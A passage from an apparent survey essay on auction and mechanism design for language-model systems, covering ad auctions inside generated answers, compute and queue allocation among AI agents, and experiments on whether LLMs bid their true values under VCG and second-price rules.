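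Training a new model for every question would be far too expensive, so MOSAIC samples instead. A model writes M candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a value rᵢ(y) for each reply y. MOSAIC then picks one reply at random, with probability proportional to

[π_ref(y) / π_gen(y)] × exp(Σᵢ rᵢ(y)/τ),

where π_ref(y) and π_gen(y) are the probabilities that the reference model and the model that wrote the candidates give to the reply. The ratio corrects for the fact that the second model may write some replies more often than the reference model would. As M grows, the result approaches what an ideally trained model would produce.

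An honest advertiser's expected value minus its payment is

τ ln Σⱼ π₋ᵢ(yⱼ) exp(rᵢ(yⱼ)/τ),

where π₋ᵢ(yⱼ) is the probability that MOSAIC would have picked candidate yⱼ if advertiser i had reported zero for everything. The expected payment is the advertiser's expected value for the reply minus this amount.

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG and derive the payments from cyclic monotonicity. Clarke payments make truthful reporting optimal when the mechanism finds the best outcome, but nobody can compute the best distribution over all possible replies. However, MOSAIC does find the best lottery over its M candidates, and its payments equal the Clarke payments for that smaller decision. If the candidates are the two responses in the earlier training example and τ is 1, the formula leaves group 1 with 0.683, the same amount it had after its Clarke payment.

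Reporting honestly is therefore an advertiser's best strategy even when the candidates are poor, as long as its report cannot affect which candidates the model writes. The reference model almost never mentions a brand, so to get useful candidates, Soumalias and colleagues give the model a short description of each advertiser, such as "offering online music lessons". The proof does not cover these descriptions, and the researchers say only that they should be accurate and easy to verify.

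The MOSAIC experiments used 50 questions, each run 25 times, with two invented advertisers per question and Llama-2 7B as the reference model. Four candidate replies generated with descriptions of the advertisers gave better results than 20 generated without them, and 20 generated with descriptions came close to the estimated ideal. The paper estimates that MOSAIC needs about as much computation as five ordinary queries.

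An advertiser may still be worse off than if there had been no auction, because a reply can harm it whether or not it takes part. MOSAIC guarantees only that an honest advertiser does not lose on average if it values every candidate reply at zero or more. In the experiments, an advertiser's value for a reply was the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the advertiser's own model and its probability under the reference model. A real advertiser would have to convert that score into money.

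### Choosing which advertisement enters an answer

Most advertisers care more about clicks than wording. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) outlines a system that writes a version of the answer for each advertisement, collects bids, predicts clicks and user satisfaction, and holds an auction. The paper leaves open whether to use VCG or the generalized second-price auction common in web search.

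*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction that chooses an advertisement for each segment of an answer, such as a sentence, without writing a version for each advertisement. It adapts retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The auction looks up advertisements instead and scores each one by multiplying the advertiser's bid per click by the advertisement's relevance and a random factor. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

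The random factor makes an advertiser's chance of winning proportional to its bid times its relevance. In one test, a bookshop with a bid of 3 and a relevance of 0.87 competed with three weaker advertisers and won 54% of the time. The auction is truthful because the random factors do not depend on the bids, so once the auctioneer has drawn them, the auction is a second-price auction. The proof assumes that an advertisement's relevance does not depend on the earlier segments.

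This design gives every advertiser some chance of appearing and puts an advertisement in every segment, even when none fits. When asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the model recommended a novel and praised a maker of computer processors in the same sentence. When the auction instead chose three advertisements at once and let the model arrange them, the answer stayed slightly closer to the version without advertisements (a similarity of 0.715 instead of 0.700), but revenue fell by about a third.

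Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, let the auction choose no advertisement. Each advertiser's minimum bid is the value assigned to ordinary content, which rises with that content's relevance, divided by the advertisement's relevance. In their example, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii, and the ordinary content is worth 1.67. An airline with a relevance of 0.62 must bid at least 2.70, and its bid of 3 qualifies. A skincare brand with a relevance of 0.49 is excluded because it bids 2, below its minimum of 3.41.

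One version then picks a single advertisement for each sentence by a lottery with truthful payments. The other uses VCG to choose a set of advertisements for the whole answer. Hajiaghayi and colleagues call both versions truthful, but Han and Dai say the auction has no formal guarantee of truthfulness when it places several advertisements at once. It is truthful in that case if an advertisement's click rate does not depend on which others appear beside it.

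Han and Dai's guarantee for the VCG version seems to need an extra condition. Advertisers must meet a minimum bid to enter, but the payment formula does not include that minimum. An advertiser whose true value is just below the minimum could therefore gain by overbidding if its advertisement would work well alongside the others.

In the Hawaii test, Han and Dai's auctions earned more per advertisement but placed fewer advertisements. Multiplying the average revenue per advertisement by the average number of advertisements per answer gives a rough figure for revenue per answer.

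| | Revenue per advertisement | Advertisements per answer | Revenue per answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per sentence, repeats allowed: Han and Dai | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.5 |
| One per sentence, repeats allowed: Hajiaghayi and colleagues | 1.13 | 3 | 3.4 |
| One per sentence, no repeats: Han and Dai | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.7 |
| One per sentence, no repeats: Hajiaghayi and colleagues | 1.06 | 3 | 3.2 |
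| Several at once: Han and Dai | 1.07 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Several at once: Hajiaghayi and colleagues | 0.88 | 3 | 2.6 |

The answers also stayed closer to the versions without advertisements, which is unsurprising when an auction inserts fewer ads. How well users are protected depends on the value the platform assigns to ordinary content, and users have no say in that value.

*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a second design with a no-advertisement option. It uses the language model to judge which of a few shortlisted advertisements fits best, or whether none does. It multiplies the model's probability for each advertisement by the bid and treats "none" as a bid of 1. If the model gives an advertisement 0.3 and "none" 0.6, the advertiser must bid more than 2 to beat "none". The winner pays the lowest bid that would have made the shortlist and won. The auction is truthful if, among other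 conditions, an advertiser's estimate of a click's value is right on average.

Advertisers can also influence where a conversation goes next. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) consider a chatbot that suggests a follow-up question and then shows one advertisement. Holding separate auctions for the question and the advertisement can be arbitrarily inefficient, so they use a single VCG auction for both.

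In their example, one seller offers professional trail-running shoes and the other offers road shoes for beginners. Asking whether the user runs on trails produces an expected value of $24, because the answer shows which advertisement to display. Asking whether the user is an experienced trail runner produces only $20.25. VCG therefore selects the first question, but the answer leaves each seller without a rival, and neither pays anything. With the second question, a second-price auction for the advertisement would have raised $3.75 on average.

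### Learning an auction that earns more

A platform that cares more about revenue than welfare may therefore not want VCG. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the most profitable way to sell a single item. If two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second-price auction raises 1/3 on average. A minimum price of 1/2 increases this to 5/12, although the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. With several items, the most profitable auction is much harder to find. In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer search for it, given the probabilities of different values, and called this automated mechanism design.

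In 2019, Dütting and another group of colleagues trained a neural network, RegretNet, to do the search. The network takes in bids and produces an allocation and payments. Training maximizes expected revenue subject to a limit on regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying:

regretᵢ = E[maximum utility from any report − utility from an honest report].

Zero regret would mean that no bidder could gain by lying, except in cases with zero probability. In practice, training searches a sample of cases for profitable lies and penalizes the network for those it finds. Some regret remains, and the search may miss the most profitable lie, so RegretNet is only approximately truthful.

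Later designs build truthfulness into the network. One approach considers only affine maximizers, which are truthful with suitable payments but may earn less than the best auction. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes published in 2024, offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Each bidder gets the option that is best according to its own report, so lying cannot help. GemNet adjusts the prices after training to prevent two bidders from choosing the same item.

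Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, train the language model to act as the auction. Given the user's question, the available advertisements and the bids, the model writes an answer that includes some of the advertisements. Its training rewards clicks in proportion to the bids and penalizes excessive advertising and formatting errors. Each advertiser pays its full bid for every click, so the click reward is also the expected revenue.

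Zhao and colleagues chose these first-price payments for convenience. A payment rule that encourages truthful bidding exists, but it depends on how the model would have responded to every lower bid, which takes a lot of computation. Under first-price payments, an advertiser that wants to maximize its profit should bid less than a click is worth to it, especially if a higher bid would bring few extra clicks. If training is perfect, honest bidding works for an advertiser that wants as much value as possible while earning a minimum return. For example, if a click is worth $10 and the advertiser requires $2 of value for every dollar spent, it should bid $5.

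In tests with simulated users, LLM-Auction earned 171 per question, compared with 107 for MOSAIC and 82 for the auction of Hajiaghayi and colleagues, and showed fewer advertisements than either. However, the researchers kept the bids fixed and counted every click at the full bid, so the results show that the trained model chose and presented advertisements well, but not how much it would earn once advertisers lowered their bids.

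### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now carries advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported in October that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation, run auctions and serve sponsored placements. Knowing that OpenAI runs auctions is not enough to know what the winners pay, because first-price, second-price and VCG auctions can set different prices for the same bids. An advertiser who does not know which rule applies cannot tell whether to bid its true value.

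## Allocating computing power and tasks among AI agents

The advertising auctions keep the problem simple by comparing a few candidate replies or filling one slot at a time. Computing power is harder to allocate because agents often need a combination of resources. An agent that analyses traffic video may need camera footage, a processor and a fast connection at the same time, and any two are useless to it without the third. Before using VCG, a designer has to know whether the platform can find the exact best allocation, because the proof of truthfulness relies on the platform doing so.

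### Why approximate solutions can reward lying

In a combinatorial auction, the platform has to find the set of compatible bids with the highest total. This problem, called winner determination, is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always solved it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Any network of points joined by lines can be turned into such an auction, where each line is an item and each point is a bidder who will pay 1 for all the lines that touch it. Two bidders can both win only if no line joins them. The best allocation therefore gives the largest set of points with no lines between them, and finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

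NP-hardness concerns worst cases, and does not by itself prove that even those take exponential time. Software solves many real auctions exactly, but a quick approximation may be better for a platform that reallocates capacity every few seconds. Suppose the platform has two processors. Bidder 1 needs both and values the pair at 10. Bidder 2 needs only the first processor, bidder 3 needs only the second, and each values the one they need at 9. The best allocation serves bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 18. A greedy algorithm that accepts the highest bid first, and then any others that still fit, serves only bidder 1, for a total of 10.

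Now suppose the platform also uses the greedy algorithm to compute Clarke payments. If bidder 2 bids honestly, it gets nothing and pays nothing. If it bids 11, the algorithm serves bidders 2 and 3. The others would have received a total value of 10 without bidder 2 and now receive 9, so bidder 2 pays 1 for a processor worth 9 to it. This lie corrects the algorithm's mistake. But if bidder 3 had not bid, the same lie would have made bidder 2 pay 10 for that processor. Bidder 2's best bid now depends on what the others do, which VCG is supposed to prevent.

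Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed that this problem is general. Clarke payments make an approximate algorithm truthful essentially only if it finds the best outcome within some set that does not depend on the bids. MOSAIC, the auction for whole replies, meets this condition by finding the best lottery over its candidates.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, simulated agents buying AI services that run on shared components with limited capacity, and measured how much the agents could gain by lying. The greedy algorithm finds the best allocation if, for any two components, the groups of services that rely on them are either nested or separate, but it can fail as in the example if two groups partly overlap.

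The researchers compared three small networks, one of which had an overlap. In the main experiment, at high load, the greedy algorithm missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds on the network with the overlap, but never by more than 5%. They then added Clarke payments and searched for profitable lies at 20 combinations of capacity and number of agents. They found none on the two networks without an overlap. On the network with one, agents could gain by lying only at the 13 combinations where the algorithm sometimes missed the best allocation. With 90 agents and full capacity, the best lie gained 0.151 on average and 0.364 at most, while welfare in the main experiment was about 0.64 per task served on that network. Agents can therefore still gain substantially by lying when the algorithm is nearly optimal.

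One remedy is for an intermediary to sell only part of the capacity, so that the limits agents face no longer overlap. The greedy algorithm then finds the best allocation of the capacity for sale, but the platform serves about 75 tasks per round instead of 92. On a network this small, the platform could more easily have kept VCG truthful by using the true optimum, which Lovén and colleagues computed for comparison, to choose the allocation and the payments.

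### Selling places in a queue

Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, avoid the difficulty by limiting the outcomes to a set they can search quickly. They consider a company whose language model has more requests than it can serve at once. Most providers sell priority at two or three fixed prices, but in the proposed auction, users bid for earlier service.

The order in which a server handles requests affects the speed of the whole system. When a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results and can reuse them for another request that begins with the same text, such as a long document. Memory is limited, so if unrelated requests come in between, the server may have to discard the results and compute them again. Harris and colleagues therefore arrange the requests in a tree, placing those that begin with the same text on the same branch. The auction considers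 only schedules that finish one branch before starting the next.

Bidders state how much moving a request from last place to first would be worth to them. A request served before half of the others gets half of that value. The auction finds the best schedule by ordering branches by average bid, highest first, and repeating this wherever a branch divides. Suppose one branch has N₁ requests with bids totalling F₁, and another has N₂ requests with bids totalling F₂. Serving the first branch earlier moves each of its requests ahead of N₂ others, which adds value proportional to N₂F₁. The reverse order adds value proportional to N₁F₂. The first branch should therefore go first if F₁/N₁ is larger than F₂/N₂.

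For example, suppose three users each submit one request. Requests A and B concern the same document, and their bids of 9 and 1 average 5. Request C is unrelated and has a bid of 6, so C goes first, followed by A and B.

| Request | Bid | Value received | Others' best total if this bid were zero | Others' total in the chosen order | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, served first | 6 | 6 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
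| A, served second | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| B, served last | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A could go first by bidding 20, but would then pay 6 for a place worth 9 and be left with 3 instead of 4.

The fourth column sets a user's bid to zero but leaves the request in the queue, because deleting the request would give the wrong payment. Without B's request, the best total for A and C would be 9, with A ahead of C. They actually get 10.5, because B's request is another one they can be placed ahead of. The auction would therefore owe B 1.50 for submitting a request, and people could make money by submitting requests they did not need.

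The payments are quick to compute because setting one bid to zero lowers the average only for the branches that contain that request. The algorithm then just has to find which neighbouring branches would overtake them. For 1,024 requests, computing the payments this way took 34 milliseconds, compared with 370 milliseconds when the whole schedule was recomputed for each user. Serving the requests took minutes, so even the slower method would have been practical.

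Harris and colleagues tested the auction on a single graphics processor running a 32-billion-parameter model. They drew users' values at random and assumed honest bids. When values were independent, the auction raised welfare by 12–18.6% over a cache-friendly schedule that ignored bids, with almost no change in waiting times. The gain reached 100% when only one group of related requests had nonzero bids. The gain also depended on how many requests the auction could reorder at once. In one workload, it was 12% with all 1,024 requests in a single batch but only 1% with batches of 32.

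The auction achieved about 80% of the welfare of a schedule that served the highest bids first. That schedule made poor use of stored results, and in the worst case it raised the average wait for a first word from 46 seconds to 559. The 80% figure understates the auction's merits, because welfare here depends on a request's place in the queue, not the number of seconds it waits. When all the stored results fitted in memory, however, the auction achieved 20% less welfare than the highest-bid schedule and saved no time.

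The proof of truthfulness covers users' bids but not the content of their requests. A user who bids nothing can be served early for free if their prompt begins the same way as those of high bidders, so users have a reason to copy popular openings. Harris and colleagues leave collusion to future work. The low cost of copying an agent would also make false-name bidding easier.

### Bidding with a budget

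An agent that sends requests all day may have a fixed budget. If it bids its full value every time, it may run out of money by noon. Bidding its full value is still the best strategy in each auction considered alone, but money spent now can't be used for a better bargain later.

Harris and colleagues designed a bidding program that multiplies a user's values by 1/(1 + μ). The number μ starts at zero, rises when the user spends more than the target for a batch, and falls when they spend less. At μ = 0.25, for example, the program bids 80% of each value. The program's total shortfall against the best plan in hindsight grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of batches, so the average loss per batch shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the mix of requests and rival bids stays stable over time.

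If every user scaled their bids by the same factor, the schedule would not change. Welfare falls when users with tight budgets scale down their bids more than others do, because their requests can then drop behind requests that are worth less. In simulations where half the users paced their spending, average welfare was 91% of the best cache-friendly schedule's welfare in one workload and 93% in another.

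### Matching requests to agents

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that assigns requests to agents run by different companies. Each request goes to at most one agent, and each agent can handle a limited number of requests. Because no request needs a bundle of agents, the platform can quickly find the best assignment by solving a network-flow problem, which is like routing water through pipes of limited capacity at the lowest cost.

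The platform predicts the quality, delay and cost of every possible match between a request and an agent, accounting for whether the agent has stored results from earlier in the conversation. It then chooses the matches that maximize total value minus cost. A client pays the cost of serving its request plus the net value that its request displaces. If an agent has time for only one of two requests, the first worth 10 and costing 2 to serve, the second worth 7 and costing 3, the first wins and its client pays 2 + (7 − 3) = 6.

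In simulations, the system cut the average cost of service by 35% and delays by a factor of up to 2.9. These figures are for the whole system, including its use of stored results, so they do not show how much the payments contributed.

Liu and colleagues claim "truthful capability reporting" in their abstract, but they analyze incentives only for clients. They assume that agents report their costs honestly because the platform can calculate those costs from token counts and prices, but an agent could still set a price above its true cost. Under this assumption, the platform can always reimburse the agents because each client pays at least the cost of its own request. If the platform also had to pay agents enough to make them reveal their costs, it could run a deficit, as VCG does in trade between a buyer and a seller.

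### Do language models bid their true values?

People often misreport under VCG even though honesty is their best strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models make the same mistakes. Its September 2026 revision compares human results in seven auction settings with those of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3-8B) and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini).

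In a second-price auction with independent values, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from its true values by an average of 0.2% of the expected honest bid, compared with 3.0% for Gemini, 8.7% for GPT-4o, 9.7% for Claude and 55% for Llama. The figure for people, reconstructed from published statistics, was about 5.6%. In this auction, people and Claude mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini was also close to the theoretical prediction in the other sealed-bid auctions with private values. In the ascending auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of going through the steps, so it recorded no bids.

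Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked for ways to improve the bids. They compared a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending one, in which the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay. The winner pays the same in both if everyone plays well, but the ascending version is easier to understand because a bidder only has to leave when the price reaches what the item is worth to it. Bidders' values ranged from $0 to $49, and the table shows the average bid minus the true value.

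| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price | Sealed bid with payoffs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | No improvement |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | −$0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | −$0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | −$2.3 |

Claude's average looks good partly because its high and low bids cancel out. Its typical error fell from $2.02 to $1.11 when the prompt explained what happens if a bidder wins or loses, and that the bid does not determine the price. Asking models to think about what their opponents would do made their bids worse. Many models wrote that they would bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but not in a second-price auction.

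An ascending auction is not always available as a fix. Lovén and colleagues list as an open problem the design of a truthful ascending auction for agents choosing among different kinds of service.

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. With the standard description, their average error was $0.03. The researchers then reworded the rule, telling bidders that their "price to win" would be the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to $2.2, while the GPT-5 models were unaffected. Claude had often mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and worked out the correct strategy for that.

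*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports trials in which the winning bidder valued an item at 90. Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, did so once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, so a platform that checked only the allocation would have missed the difference in bidding.

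None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The results for newer models suggest that simple second-price auctions are no longer difficult for them, but Claude Sonnet 5's errors are a reason to test each model with the exact wording it will be given. Every auction sold a single item, and the model was given the item's value except in two of the seven settings of Shah and colleagues, where bidders received only a noisy estimate. So the results don't show whether a model can sensibly value hundreds of combinations of processors, data and deadlines.

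A developer can avoid many of these errors by using the model only to estimate what the task is worth and having ordinary software submit that estimate as the bid. This works because the best bid under VCG is the true value, unless a budget limits what the agent can bid.

### When preferences depend on the prompt

A more basic objection is that VCG cannot work for language models because their preferences depend on the prompt. If a small change in wording changes an agent's preferences, the agent may have no true value to report.

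The proof that VCG is truthful requires only that each participant have a definite value for each outcome when it reports, and that this value not depend on the reports. Values can therefore change from one prompt to the next. Suppose a company's agent bids for an hour of computing time against a rival who values it at 15. If the company needs the results tonight and the hour is worth 20 to it, an honest agent bids 20, wins, pays 15 and leaves the company 5 better off. If the company then changes the prompt because the results can wait until tomorrow, and the hour is now worth only 12, the agent should bid 12 and lose. VCG then correctly gives the hour to the rival, who values it more.

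But suppose the company still needs the results tonight, and the agent bids 12 because someone has reworded the auction rules. The bid is the same, but it now misreports what the hour is worth to the company. Honesty is still the best strategy, and the agent has failed to follow it. As a result, the company loses the 5 it would have gained, and the hour goes to someone who values it less.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly show this second kind of failure. Their prompts stated the item's value, so rewording the rules could change Claude Sonnet 5's bid but not the value itself. Telling the older models to be risk-averse also lowered their bids. Zhu and colleagues point out that lowering the bid for this reason is also a mistake, because bidding the true value is best for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

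The objection is stronger when the prompt describes the task and leaves the agent to decide what it is worth. If two equivalent descriptions lead the agent to values of 20 and 12, at least one value is wrong about what the company would pay, and the company can correct it. If the agent acts for nobody, there may be no independent way to tell which value is right. VCG can still add up the reported values, but it is unclear whose welfare the total measures. Rivals may also be able to influence the agent's valuation by sending it messages before it bids, and VCG payments don't discourage this.
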